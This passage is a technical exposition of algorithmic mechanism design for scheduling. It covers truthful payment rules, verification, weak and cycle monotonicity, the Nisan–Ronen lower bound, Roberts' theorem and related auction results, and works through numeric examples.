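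VCG payments don't have this freedom, because their prices must make the owner weigh its own cost correctly. Measuring how long the work takes removes that cost from the owner's utility.

### What the mechanism takes for granted

The refund has to match the cost of an hour exactly. Suppose an hour of machine time costs owner 1 only 0.9. In the running example, machine 2 takes 11 hours, so owner 1 could stretch its 10-hour task to 11 hours without delaying the project and would gain 0.1. If the buyer had cut the bonus to 1%, owner 1 would gain from stretching the task even when that delayed the project.

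A more serious problem arises if delays cost the owner nothing. Nisan and Ronen assume that an owner who takes 11 hours bears the cost of 11 hours. If the owner could instead finish in 10, report completion at hour 11 and use the spare hour for something else, it would receive compensation of 11 for a cost of 10, the same profit as under the failed rule that reimbursed reported costs. Owner 1, whose true time is 3 hours per task, could again report 11, do one task, wait until hour 11 to report completion and leave the other task to the slower machine.

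The buyer must also find the best schedule exactly, which is computationally hard. Nisan and Ronen prove that the same payments stop being truthful with any approximate algorithm that guarantees a finite ratio. Suppose the algorithm gives both tasks in the running example to machine 1, for a makespan of 20. Owner 1 could report a million hours for task B, and the buyer can't disprove this because machine 1 will never run B. If the algorithm now splits the tasks, owner 1 gains from the lie, because the bonus improves from $-20$ to $-11$. If it instead gives both tasks to machine 2, for a makespan of 22, then with owner 1's report unchanged, owner 2 gains by reporting a million hours for A. The algorithm has to split the tasks to keep its guarantee, and owner 2's bonus improves from $-22$ to $-11$. Either way, one of the two owners has a profitable lie.

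A fast mechanism exists for a restricted case in which the number of machines is fixed and all processing times have known upper and lower limits. The buyer rounds every time up to a multiple of a small unit, solves the rounded problem exactly, refunds owners for the exact measured times and calculates the bonus from the rounded ones. Owners have no reason to report a time that rounds differently from the true one, and the makespan is within a factor $1 + \varepsilon$ of the best for any chosen $\varepsilon > 0$.

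### Catching only understated costs

Researchers later studied how much the buyer needs to observe. Penna and Ventre (2008), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms with Verification Yielding Optimal Solutions*, let owners delay for free, so the buyer can't infer from a long running time that a machine is slow. The buyer can still catch an owner who understated its cost, because the machine can't finish by the promised time. An owner who is caught receives no payment, and everyone else receives a payment that depends only on the reports.

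This is enough to minimise the makespan exactly, provided the buyer knows an upper limit $\ell$ on what any allocation could cost an owner. The mechanism treats each owner's report as a list of costs, one for each of the $a$ possible allocations. For each allocation the buyer did not choose, it calculates a threshold, which is the highest cost the owner could have reported for that allocation and still have had it chosen. If no reported cost would have led the buyer to choose that allocation, the threshold is zero. The owner receives $a^2 \ell$ minus the sum of the thresholds.

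The running example has four allocations. Let $\ell$ be 100 and let the buyer break ties by giving A to machine 1.

- If owner 1 is honest, only one other allocation was within its reach, the one that gives it both tasks, with a threshold of 11. It receives $1600 - 11 = 1589$.
- If it reports 15 hours per task, it still gets only A, but the buyer would now accept 15 for both tasks or 15 for B alone. The payment drops to $1600 - 30 = 1570$.
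- If it reports 5 hours per task, it gets both, takes 20 hours instead of the promised 10, and receives nothing.

Overstating thus lowers the payment or leaves it unchanged, and understating risks the whole prize. The prize is enormous compared with the 10 hours of work, because with 10 machines and 30 tasks, $a$ is $10^{30}$ and the formula squares it. Penna and Ventre do not consider the size of payments.

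The construction works for any objective that never falls when an owner's cost rises, including the sum and the maximum. Penna and Ventre show that it can fail if the objective lacks this property or if the buyer breaks ties inconsistently.

Verification also helps against owners who act together, as the two owners in the running example could under VCG payments. Without verification, mechanisms that resist such coalitions have to choose the same outcome whatever the owners report. *Optimal collusion-resistant mechanisms with verification* (Penna and Ventre, 2014) gives the first general construction that resists coalitions of any size whose members can pay each other.

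*The Power of Verification for One-Parameter Agents* (Auletta, De Prisco and colleagues, 2004) considers machines that differ only in speed, where the buyer can check only machines that received at least one job. When a constant bounds the speeds, it gives a truthful mechanism whose makespan is within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the best.

### Spot checks and imperfect evidence

Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design*, show that detecting only large lies does not help a buyer when the set of types is convex, as it is for lists of processing times. If an agent can report only types within some distance $\varepsilon$ of its true type, the buyer can truthfully implement exactly the same rules as with no verification, however small $\varepsilon$ is. A buyer who could rule out any report more than a minute away from the truth would still be unable to minimise the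 makespan, because a series of small lies constrains the prices as much as one large lie does. Penna and Ventre's check is different because it catches even the smallest understatement.

Caragiannis and colleagues then let detection be probabilistic. Suppose every lie is caught with probability at least $q$, and an agent who is caught loses its payment. If the most a lie could gain is $\Delta$, the buyer can add $\Delta / q$ to every payment. A liar expects to lose at least $q \cdot \Delta/q = \Delta$, so no lie is profitable. With a 1% chance of detection and a possible gain of 1, the extra payment is 100. When types are bounded, this makes any outcome rule implementable, including the min-max rule, if the buyer can afford the payments.

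They describe how such a check might work in scheduling. The buyer checks a machine once, at a random moment within $\delta$ hours of its promised finishing time, and withholds payment if the machine has stopped before that time or is still running after it. The chance of catching a lie rises in proportion to the error in the promised time, up to one half. With $\delta$ at half an hour, an error of one minute has a 1 in 60 chance of detection. If times can take any value, this chance shrinks to zero as the lie gets smaller, and the theorem no longer applies. It would apply if the true times were whole minutes and owners had to report whole minutes, except that, as Caragiannis and colleagues point out, the buyer can't catch a machine that has no work. Whether a machine has work depends on what the other owners report, and their model doesn't cover that dependence.

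When payments are costly to the designer, better evidence helps gradually. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, study a principal who wants to maximise profit and can give an agent a test that its true type passes with some probability. As the tests improve, the best mechanism moves continuously from the one without verification to one that leaves the agent no surplus. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) considers exam grading, where students all want to claim a high grade and the examiner wants to check as few exams as possible. It finds the best trade-off between checking and biased grades when a check always reveals the truth. Noisy checks require negative grades and either more checking or more bias.

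Noise can also come from the work itself, when owners don't know in advance how long a job will take. *Mechanism Design for Scheduling with Uncertain Execution Time* (Conitzer and Vidali, 2014) studies a single job that the buyer can move between machines. Each owner knows only the chance that their machine will finish the job in each hour it works. The goal is to minimise the expected total time, which is a sum, but Groves payments calculated from the owners' reports still fail.

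In one example, machine 1 has a 40% chance of finishing in its first hour and 10% in each later hour. Machine 2 has 30% and then 10%, and machine 3 has 20% in every hour. The best plan is to try machine 1 for an hour, then machine 2 for an hour, then machine 3 until the job is done. If machine 1 fails, the others need $1 + 0.7 \times 5 = 4.5$ hours on average, so the Groves formula sets owner 1's charge at $0.6 \times 4.5 = 2.7$. If owner 1 claims a 50% chance, the plan stays the same but the charge falls to 2.25. Owner 1 could also do no work, since the payment doesn't depend on its performance.

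Conitzer and Vidali repair this by charging each owner for the hours the other machines actually spend. Owner 1 can no longer lower its bill by overstating its chances, and its bill rises if it fails to work. The guarantee is weaker than a dominant strategy, because owner 1's payment now depends on how the other machines perform. Honesty is best for each owner if the others are honest and do their work.

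## Why no payment rule can minimise the maximum exactly

Groves payments fail for the makespan, and so do payments that charge each owner for it, but a buyer could try infinitely many other formulas. To rule them all out, we use the fact that in every truthful mechanism, each owner in effect chooses from a price list that its own report cannot change.

### Every truthful mechanism offers a price list

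In every truthful mechanism, an owner's payment can depend only on which tasks the owner gets and what the other owners report. Nisan's proof that only Groves payments reach the smallest sum used this fact, and Nisan and Ronen use it for the makespan. As before, $P_1(S)$ is the payment for the set of tasks $S$, given the others' reports.

A truthful mechanism must also give owner 1 the set with the highest profit, $P_1(S) - t_1(S)$, among the sets the owner could get by changing its report. If another of these sets were more profitable, the owner would send the report that leads to it.

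In the running example, the VCG price list for owner 1 is 11 for A, 11 for B and 22 for both, so an owner with times of 10 for A and 12 for B would choose only A.

The converse also holds. If the buyer fixes a price list for owner 1 and gives it whichever set of tasks is most profitable at its reported times, owner 1 has no reason to lie. The hard part is making several owners' choices fit together, as Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006) note in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*. Their example is an auction, where the buyers' choices must not add up to more units than the seller has. In scheduling, every task must go to exactly one machine. A buyer who wants the shortest schedule would need price lists that always make the owners' separate choices produce that schedule.

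### Differences in cost and levels of cost

An agent choosing between outcomes X and Y prefers Y if the extra payment for Y exceeds the extra cost of Y. Raising both costs by 10 doesn't change the agent's choice, because only the difference between them matters.

The min-sum objective depends on the same difference. With two agents, Y has the smaller sum if agent 1's extra cost for Y is less than the amount agent 2 saves. So the buyer can set the extra payment for Y equal to that saving, and agent 1 will choose the outcome with the smaller sum.

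The maximum also depends on how high the costs are. Suppose agent 2's costs are 5 for X and 4 for Y, and agent 1 has one of two possible types.

| Agent 1's costs for X and Y | Largest cost at X | Largest cost at Y | Min-max choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 5 | **4** | Y |
| 10 and 11 | **10** | 11 | X |

If agent 1 has costs 0 and 2 for the two outcomes, agent 2 bears the larger cost either way, so the buyer picks the outcome that costs agent 2 less. If agent 1 instead has costs 10 and 11, agent 1 bears the larger cost, and the buyer picks the outcome that costs agent 1 less.

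An agent whose costs are 0 for X and 2 for Y will accept Y only if the payment for Y is at least 2 more than the payment for X. An agent whose costs are 10 for X and 11 for Y will accept X only if the payment for Y is at most 1 more than the payment for X. No pair of prices meets both conditions, and the buyer can't offer each type its own prices because it learns the type only from the agent's report.

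The min-sum rule avoids this problem with these numbers. Agent 2 saves 1 if the buyer picks Y, so an extra payment of 1 for Y works for both types. The first type takes X, where the sum is 5 instead of 6, and the second is indifferent between X and Y, where the sum is 15 either way.

In *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness*, Mu'alem and Schapira (2015) discuss a related goal, which they trace to the philosopher John Rawls, of choosing the outcome in which the least satisfied participant is as well off as possible. The same example rules out this goal, because if each agent values an outcome at 20 minus its cost, the smallest value is highest exactly where the largest cost is lowest. They add that work by Bikhchandani and colleagues rules it out even in a very restricted kind of auction for several goods.

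### The same clash in a schedule

An agent in the example above could have any cost for each outcome, but a machine owner's costs must add up across tasks. Even with this restriction, the clash remains when the buyer wants to minimise the makespan.

Suppose machine 2 needs 60 hours for A and 50 for B. The table gives the makespan of each allocation for two possible types of owner 1.

| Allocation | Machine 1 needs 50 for A, 1 for B | Machine 1 needs 10 for A, 20 for B |
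|---|---|---|
| A and B on machine 1 | 51 | **30** |
| A on machine 1, B on machine 2 | **50** | 50 |
| B on machine 1, A on machine 2 | 60 | 60 |
| A and B on machine 2 | 110 | 110 |

Let $d$ be the extra payment owner 1 gets for doing B as well as A. If owner 1 takes 50 for A and 1 for B, it must prefer to do A alone, so $d \le 1$. If it takes 10 for A and 20 for B, it must prefer to do both, so $d \ge 20$.

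Whatever $d$ is, at least one of these owners gains by lying. If $d$ is above 1, the owner with times of 50 and 1 can report 10 and 20, work one more hour and gain $d - 1$. If $d$ is below 20, the owner with times of 10 and 20 can report 50 and 1, avoid B and gain $20 - d$. Each column has only one best schedule, so the buyer can't fix this by breaking ties differently.

Owner 1 bears the time for A whether or not it also does B, so it decides about B by comparing only the time for B with $d$. But the shortest schedule also depends on the time for A. Suppose machine 2 needs 50 hours for B. If machine 1 needs 50 hours for A and 1 hour for B, machine 2 should do B. If machine 1 needs 10 hours for A and 20 hours for B, machine 1 should do both. Under VCG payments $d$ is 50, the time machine 2 needs for B, so owner 1 does both tasks in either case.

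In this example one type is faster at A and the other at B. When an owner's private information is a single speed, that can't happen, and truthful mechanisms can minimise the makespan exactly.

### Weak monotonicity

The prices dropped out of these arguments, leaving a contradiction between costs. In general, fix the other owners' reports and take two types $t$ and $t'$ of one owner. Suppose the owner gets the set $S$ when it reports $t$ and the set $S'$ when it reports $t'$. An allocation rule is *weakly monotone* if, for every owner, all reports from the others and every such pair of types,

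$$t'(S') - t'(S) \;\le\; t(S') - t(S).$$

In words, if a change in the owner's type moves the owner from $S$ to $S'$, then $S'$ must not have become more expensive relative to $S$.

Every truthful mechanism satisfies this condition. As in Nisan's proof about Groves payments, neither type may gain by imitating the other, so

$$t'(S') - t'(S) \;\le\; P(S') - P(S) \;\le\; t(S') - t(S).$$

Leaving out the prices in the middle gives weak monotonicity. ∎

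In scheduling, the condition has a simple form. Let $a_j$ be 1 if the owner gets task $j$ when it reports $t$ and 0 if not, and let $a'_j$ be the same for $t'$. Then

$$\sum_j (a'_j - a_j)(t'_j - t_j) \le 0.$$

In particular, if an owner's time for one task rises and nothing else changes, the owner can't gain that task. The min-max rule breaks the condition when owner 1's times change from (50, 1) to (10, 20). Owner 1 keeps A, which contributes nothing to the sum, and gains B, whose time has risen by 19, so the sum is 19.

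The min-sum rule always passes. Let $R(a)$ be the total cost that the other owners report for allocation $a$. Suppose the buyer picks $a$ when owner $i$ reports $t$ and $a'$ when it reports $t'$. Because each choice minimises the total,

$$t(a_i) + R(a) \le t(a'_i) + R(a'), \qquad t'(a'_i) + R(a') \le t'(a_i) + R(a).$$

When we add these inequalities, $R(a)$ and $R(a')$ appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves weak monotonicity. The argument still works if the buyer uses weights and surcharges. If we replace each sum with a maximum, the others' costs are inside the maximum and do not cancel.

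### When a monotone rule has truthful payments

Weak monotonicity refers only to the allocation, so a buyer could check a rule without considering payments. But a rule that passes the check may still have no truthful payments. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with one agent, three outcomes and three possible types. The agent here is a buyer who pays for the outcome, and the table shows what each outcome is worth to each type.

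| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | The rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 55 | 70 | Outcome 1 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 60 | 85 | Outcome 2 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 40 | 75 | Outcome 3 |

Let outcome 1 be free. To stop types 1 and 2 from claiming to be each other, the price of outcome 2 must be between 55 and 60. For types 2 and 3, the price of outcome 3 must be between 25 and 35 higher than that of outcome 2. For types 1 and 3, the price of outcome 3 must be between 70 and 75. Each pair of types has prices that work, so the rule is weakly monotone. But the first two conditions require a price of at least $55 + 25 = 80$ for outcome 3, which is above the limit of 75, so type 3 would claim to be type 1.

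Jean-Charles Rochet found the condition that works for any set of types in 1987. It applies the same test to cycles of any length. Take types $t^1, \ldots, t^K$ of one owner, who gets the sets $S_1, \ldots, S_K$ when it reports them, and let $S_{K+1} = S_1$. An allocation rule satisfies *cycle monotonicity* if

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\, t^k(S_{k+1}) - t^k(S_k) \,\big] \ge 0$$

for every such cycle. The condition is necessary because each type must not gain by imitating the next one, and the prices cancel when we add these inequalities around the cycle. With $K = 2$ it is weak monotonicity. In the three-type example, with values as negative costs, the sum is $55 + 25 - 75 = 5$ with the sign reversed, so the cycle total is $-5$ and the rule fails. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, explains that he was extending a theorem by the mathematician Rockafellar about convex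 functions.

The condition is also sufficient, because it lets the buyer use shortest distances on a map as prices. Lavi and Swamy give this argument in *Truthful Mechanism Design for Multi-Dimensional Scheduling via Cycle Monotonicity*. Each set of tasks the owner could get is a point on the map. The arrow from $S$ to $S'$ has as its length the smallest value that $t(S') - t(S)$ takes, or approaches, among the types that get $S$. Honesty requires the price of $S'$ to be at most the price of $S$ plus the length of the arrow. The shortest distances from any fixed starting point satisfy this, and they exist as long as no round trip has negative length, which cycle monotonicity guarantees.

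In the earlier single-task example, owner 2 reports 11 and the lower report wins. The arrow from "no task" to "the task" has length 11, because owner 1 gets nothing only if its time is at least 11. The arrow back has length $-11$, so the round trip has length 0. The distance to "the task" is 11, which is the Vickrey price. For the min-max rule with machine 2's times of 60 and 50, the arrow from "A" to "A and B" has length at most 1 and the arrow back has length at most $-20$. This round trip has length at most $-19$, so repeating it shortens the distance without limit, and no prices exist.

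Checking pairs of types is sufficient when the set of types is rich enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved this for deterministic rules where the agent can have any values that respect a given ranking of the outcomes. The idea is easiest to follow when an agent can have any cost for each outcome.

Choose one outcome $r$ as a reference and pay nothing for it. For every other outcome, set the highest payment that would not tempt any type that gets $r$. Weak monotonicity then implies two facts. A type that would earn more from $r$ than from $y$ never gets $y$, and a type that would earn more from some other outcome than from $r$ never gets $r$. Now suppose a type gets $y$ but would earn more from $x$. Lower its cost for $y$ by a tiny amount and its cost for $r$ by enough that $r$ becomes more profitable than $y$ but less profitable than $x$. The new type can get neither $y$ nor $r$, so it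 gets some outcome whose cost did not change. The agent has then moved away from $y$ just as $y$ became cheaper, which weak monotonicity forbids. ∎

Saks and Yu proved in 2005 that passing the test for pairs guarantees that truthful payments exist whenever the set of types is convex and the number of outcomes is finite. Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Monotonicity and Implementability*, extended the result to sets that become convex once we add their limit points. This covers owners' times restricted to fractions, for example, but not to whole hours. A connected set of types isn't enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues extend their three-type example to every point on the edges of the triangle joining the three types, and the rule still passes the test for pairs but has no truthful payments.

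Lists of processing times form a convex set, so an allocation rule for unrelated machines has truthful payments if and only if it is weakly monotone, as *Improved Lower Bounds for Truthful Scheduling* (2020) states. A buyer looking for the best truthful mechanism can therefore ignore payments and search among the weakly monotone rules.

### No ratio below 2

The example with machine 2's times of 60 and 50 shows only that a truthful mechanism must sometimes miss the best schedule. It could miss by very little, because giving machine 1 both tasks takes 51 hours when 50 is possible. Nisan and Ronen proved the much stronger result that no deterministic truthful mechanism has an approximation ratio below 2.

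Their proof uses a consequence of weak monotonicity. Suppose an owner's times fall for all the tasks it has and rise for all the tasks it doesn't have. Then it keeps exactly the same tasks. To see this, look at the terms $(a'_j - a_j)(t'_j - t_j)$. If the owner has task $j$, its time falls and $a'_j - a_j$ is 0 or $-1$, so the term is zero or positive. If the owner doesn't have task $j$, its time rises and $a'_j - a_j$ is 0 or 1, so the term is again zero or positive. But the terms must add up to at most zero. Every term is therefore zero, and no task has moved. ∎

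Now take two machines and $m \ge 3$ tasks, and let each machine need 1 hour for each task. Say machine 2 gets $q$ tasks, at least as many as machine 1. (If machine 1 gets more, swap the names.)

**If $q$ is even,** lower machine 1's times to a tiny $\varepsilon$ for the tasks it has and raise them to $1 + \varepsilon$ for the others. Machine 1 keeps the same tasks, so machine 2 keeps its $q$ tasks and finishes after $q$ hours. The buyer could do much better by moving half of machine 2's tasks to machine 1. Machine 2 would then finish after $q/2$ hours and machine 1 after at most $q/2 + m\varepsilon$. The ratio is at least

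$$\frac{q}{q/2 + m\varepsilon},$$

which approaches 2 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

**If $q$ is odd,** it is at least 3, and the buyer can't split machine 2's tasks equally. So change machine 1's times as before, then change machine 2's. Lower its time to $\varepsilon$ for one of its tasks and to $1 - \varepsilon$ for the rest of them, and raise it to $1 + \varepsilon$ for machine 1's tasks. Machine 2 keeps its tasks, and it needs slightly less than $q - 1$ hours for them. Since $q - 1$ is even, the buyer could again move half of the long tasks to machine 1 and finish in about $(q-1)/2$ hours. ∎

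With four tasks that the mechanism splits two and two, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the times look like this.

| | Machine 1's two tasks | Machine 2's two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.01 each | 1.01 each |
| Machine 2 | 1 each | 1 each |

The mechanism's schedule takes 2 hours. With one task moved from machine 2 to machine 1, the schedule would take $0.01 + 0.01 + 1.01 = 1.03$ hours, so the mechanism's schedule takes about 1.94 times as long.

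The buyer can't make that move because owner 1's price list can't change with owner 1's report. When machine 1 needed 1 hour for every task, its owner got two tasks, so the list must offer at most 1 more for a third. When machine 1 becomes nearly idle, the buyer would like to give it a third task, but that task now costs the owner 1.01, which is more than the list adds for it.

With more than two machines, the same proof applies if the others are so slow that giving them any task would push the ratio above 2. The bound is exact for two machines, because VCG payments achieve a ratio of 2. Christodoulou and colleagues note that with more machines, machine $i$ may keep the same tasks while tasks move among the other machines, and the proof that the limit is $n$ had to deal with this.

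### Easier versions of the problem

Lavi and Swamy study a case where the buyer knows more about the machines than in the basic model. Each task is either short or long on each machine, and everyone knows the two possible times. An owner's only secret is which tasks are short on their machine. They show that even then, no payment rule can both give owners a reason to report truthfully and always produce the shortest schedule.

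A version of their example has seven tasks, with 2 hours for a short task and 5 for a long one. At first, on both machines, tasks 1 to 5 are short and tasks 6 and 7 are long. The best schedule gives tasks 1 to 5 to one machine and tasks 6 and 7 to the other, and both finish after 10 hours. Any other grouping takes at least 11 hours.

Suppose a truthful mechanism finds the best schedule and gives machine 2 tasks 6 and 7. If those two tasks then become short on machine 2 and the other five become long on it, machine 2 keeps the same tasks, so machine 1 still needs 10 hours. Moving one of machine 1's tasks to machine 2 would reduce the makespan to 9. A truthful mechanism therefore has a ratio of at least 11/10 with the original times or 10/9 with the changed ones, which gives the lower bound of 11/10 that Anastasiadis and colleagues cite for this problem.

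For this version, Lavi and Swamy give a deterministic truthful mechanism whose makespan is at most twice the best possible for any number of machines. Two possible times per task do not form a convex set, so checking pairs of types would not guarantee that payments exist. They therefore designed an allocation rule that satisfies cycle monotonicity and derived the payments from the proof.

Economists often use a weaker standard, under which honesty need only be best on average. Mu'alem and Schapira prove that even under this standard, no deterministic mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 1.2.

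## Roberts' theorem: when only weighted sums can be implemented

Weak monotonicity rules out the min-max rule but doesn't describe the rules that remain. These include the affine maximizers, which use weights and surcharges. In 1979 the economist Kevin Roberts proved that affine maximizers are the only truthful rules if agents can have any preferences at all.

### The theorem

Take a finite list of at least three outcomes. Each agent $i$ may have any real number as its cost $t_i(a)$ for each outcome $a$, and that cost may depend on the whole outcome, including what the other agents do. Suppose a rule has truthful payments, and every outcome on the list is attainable, meaning that some reports lead to it. Then there are weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, not all zero, and a constant $c(a)$ for each outcome, such that the rule always picks an outcome that minimises

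$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, t_i(a) + c(a).$$

Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state the theorem for values, which are costs with the sign reversed. They compare it with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers the same setting without payments. Under that theorem, only dictatorships are truthful, so one agent's favourite outcome always wins. A dictatorship is a weighted sum in which only one weight is positive, and payments make it possible to implement the other weighted sums too.

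The converse holds when all the weights are positive, because the payments for weighted sums derived earlier make the rule truthful. It can fail when some weights are zero. *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) gives an example in which the buyer always picks agent 1's favourite outcome and breaks ties by choosing the one agent 2 likes least. This rule is an affine maximizer with all the weight on agent 1, but agent 2 can gain by lying about its preferences. Requiring the tie-breaking to be truthful as well fixes the problem.

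### Why the boundary has to be straight

Dobzinski and Nisan call the original proof "somewhat 'magical'" in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem* (2009), which gives an easier one. *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem* (Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan, 2009) also gives easier proofs. The version below follows Mishra and Sen, who begin with a buyer who treats all outcomes alike. It does not cover ties.

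If the buyer picks X, and X then becomes cheaper relative to every other outcome for every agent, the buyer must still pick X. We can show this by changing the agents' reports one at a time. Weak monotonicity forbids each change from moving the buyer to another outcome Y, because Y has become more expensive relative to X for that agent.

It follows that only differences in cost matter when the buyer compares two outcomes. Suppose the buyer picks X at one table of costs, and in a second table the extra cost of Y over X is larger for every agent. Then the buyer can't pick Y at the second table. To see why, consider a third table in which each agent's extra cost for Y over X lies between its values in the first two, and every other outcome is enormously expensive. X is cheaper relative to every other outcome in the third table than in the first, so the buyer picks X there. But if the buyer picked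 Y at the second table, it would also have to pick Y at the third, because Y is cheaper relative to every other outcome in the third table than in the second.

Call a list of cost changes, one for each agent, an *improvement* if the buyer would move to an outcome that brings those changes. With two agents, suppose that $(-3, +1)$ and $(-2, +1)$ are both improvements. Let Y differ from Z by the first list and X differ from Y by the second, and suppose all other outcomes are too expensive for the buyer to pick. The buyer won't pick Z, because moving to Y is an improvement, and it won't pick Y, because moving to X is an improvement. So it picks X, and the combined change $(-5, +2)$ is an improvement too.

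Sums of improvements are therefore improvements. Halves are as well. If half of an improvement were not one, its reverse would be, and adding that reverse to itself would make the reverse of the original an improvement. Now plot the change in agent 1's cost on one axis and the change in agent 2's cost on the other. The improvements fill one side of some boundary through the origin. Because sums and fractions of improvements are improvements, this region has no dents. The region on the other side is its mirror image, so it has no dents either, and the boundary must be a straight line, $\lambda_1 d_1 + \lambda_2 d_2 = 0$. Neither weight is negative, because a saving for everyone is always an improvement. ∎

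If the buyer doesn't treat all outcomes alike, the line for each pair of outcomes may be shifted a fixed distance from the origin. These shifts are the surcharges.

### The min-max rule is not a weighted sum

In the earlier two-outcome example, agent 2's costs were 5 for X and 4 for Y. The min-max rule picked Y when agent 1's costs were 0 and 2, and X when they were 10 and 11. Let $g$ be the surcharge on Y minus the surcharge on X. An affine maximizer that made the same choices would need

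$$2\lambda_1 - \lambda_2 + g \le 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_1 - \lambda_2 + g \ge 0.$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives $\lambda_1 \le 0$, so agent 1's weight is zero. Swapping the agents' roles shows that agent 2's weight is also zero, but Roberts' theorem requires at least one positive weight. Any other outcomes on the list can cost 1,000 each, so they don't affect the argument.

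The min-max rule already fails at the second step of the proof, because it depends on the level of costs as well as their differences. That step doesn't need a third outcome, although the next one does.

### Two outcomes

If there are only two outcomes, the buyer can't combine improvements by passing through a third, and the boundary may curve. Suppose the buyer has one task and gives it to machine 1 rather than machine 2 whenever $t_1^2 < t_2$. If owner 2 reports 9, the buyer offers owner 1 a price of 3. If owner 1 reports 2, the buyer offers owner 2 a price of 4. Neither owner can change the price it faces, so the mechanism is truthful. But no weighted sum with a surcharge has the curve $t_2 = t_1^2$ as its boundary. Carbajal and colleagues show that a buyer with two outcomes can use almost any increasing function of the agents' cost differences in this way.

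This freedom doesn't help minimise the maximum cost. With a single task, the shortest schedule also has the lowest total cost, so VCG payments already achieve it. In the example with X and Y, which also has only two outcomes, no payments can support the min-max rule.

### Auctions that escape the theorem

The proof also relied on being able to raise the cost of any outcome enormously without changing the cost of the others. Mishra and Sen study the case where every value must lie between fixed limits, such as 0 and 1. They show that the theorem still holds for a buyer who treats all outcomes alike, but that other buyers can also use rules that are not weighted sums. In one example with three outcomes, the buyer adds up the agents' values but ignores agent 2's preference for outcome $b$ once agent 1 prefers outcome $c$ to $b$ by at least 0.5.

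Many practical problems restrict preferences in another way, because each agent cares only about what it gets. Dobzinski and Nisan (2010), in *Multi-Unit Auctions*, studied the sale of identical items to two bidders. Contrary to their expectations, they found truthful auctions that are not affine maximizers but come arbitrarily close to the highest total value.

These are called *Triage auctions*. In the two-item version, Bob usually faces the VCG prices. If he takes both items, he pays Alice's value for both. If he takes one, he pays her value for two items minus her value for one. The auctioneer departs from these prices when Alice's value for one item is a very small or very large share of her value for both. The table uses cut-offs of 20% and 80%.

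| Alice's value for one item, for two | VCG price to Bob for one, for two | Triage price to Bob for one, for two |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 | 10, 10 | 8, 10 |
| 5, 10 | 5, 10 | 5, 10 |
| 9, 10 | 1, 10 | 2.25, 11.25 |

Alice's prices depend on Bob's values in the same way. Suppose Alice needs both items and values the pair at 10, while Bob wants only one and values it at 9. Bob buys one item for 8. Alice would have to pay 11.25 for the pair, so she buys nothing and one item goes unsold. The higher prices in the last row are necessary because, at the VCG price of 9, Alice would have bought both items, and the auctioneer would have sold three items while owning two.

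The total value here is 9, but 10 was possible. With these cut-offs, the best possible total is never more than 1.25 times what the auction achieves, and this factor approaches 1 as the cut-offs approach 0% and 100%.

To see that this is not an affine maximizer, suppose Alice needs both items. If Bob also needs both, he wins whenever his value exceeds hers, so the two weights must be equal and there is no surcharge between these two outcomes. But if Bob wants only one item, he wins when his value exceeds 80% of hers. With equal weights, a fixed surcharge would have to equal the gap between her value and the value he must exceed, but that gap is 2 when her value is 10 and 20 when her value is 100.

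The unsold item matters because a truthful auction that always sells all the items to two bidders must be an affine maximizer if the bidders never value a bundle at more than the sum of its parts. Dobzinski and Sundararajan (2008) proved this in *On characterizations of truthful mechanisms for combinatorial auctions and scheduling*. When everything is sold, whatever one bidder doesn't get goes to the other, so each bidder's own bundle fixes the entire outcome.

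### Two machines

Scheduling also assigns every task, but machine owners have less freedom in the costs they can report than those bidders. With two tasks, an owner's costs for the four allocations are $0$, $t_A$, $t_B$ and $t_A + t_B$. The owner can't claim an enormous cost for doing both tasks and a low cost for doing either one alone, so the second step of Roberts' proof fails, and his theorem doesn't settle whether only weighted sums can be implemented in scheduling.

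Some truthful scheduling mechanisms are not affine maximizers. For example, the buyer could assign task A by the curved rule above and task B to whoever reports the lowest time. Such a mechanism is *task-independent*, meaning that it assigns each task using only the times reported for that task.

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Vidali (2008), in *A characterization of 2-player mechanisms for scheduling*, characterised the *decisive* truthful mechanisms for two machines when times can be negative. A mechanism is decisive if each owner can force any allocation by reporting extreme times. Every such mechanism splits the tasks into groups and handles each group separately, using an affine maximizer for any group of two or more tasks and a task-independent rule for any task on its own.

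The heart of the proof is a fact about price lists. Take two tasks, fix owner 2's reports, and let owner 1 face prices $P(A)$, $P(B)$ and $P(AB)$, with nothing for no tasks. Let

$$D = P(AB) - P(A) - P(B).$$

$P(A)$ can depend only on machine 2's time for A. If machine 1's time for B is long enough, machine 2 does B in any case. Owner 2 then takes A as well if the extra payment for A exceeds machine 2's time for A. Owner 2's report can't change that payment, so machine 2's time for B has no influence on who gets A, and therefore none on owner 1's price for A. In the same way, $P(AB) - P(B)$, the extra payment for A when machine 1 is doing B anyway, depends only on machine 2's time for A. So $D$ depends only on machine 2's time for A. The same argument with the tasks swapped shows that $D$ depends only on machine 2's time for B, so $D$ must be constant.

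The earlier surcharge of 2 for giving both tasks to one machine is an example. When machine 2 needs 11 hours per task, owner 1's prices are 13 for either task alone and 22 for both, so $D = -4$. When machine 2 needs 110 hours per task, the prices are 112 and 220, and $D$ is again $-4$.

If $D = 0$, owner 1 decides about each task separately and the mechanism is task-independent. If $D$ is positive, at some reports a tiny change moves both tasks from one machine to the other. Owner 1 gives up both tasks when its total time exceeds $P(AB)$, which is a function of machine 2's time for A plus a function of its time for B. Owner 2 is also deciding about both tasks at once, so only the sum of its times can matter, and the two functions must therefore be straight lines with the same slope. That slope is the ratio of the owners' weights, and the constants are the surcharges. If $D$ is negative, the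 tasks swap machines instead, and the difference between the times replaces their sum. Much of the full proof goes into showing that the two owners' boundaries coincide.

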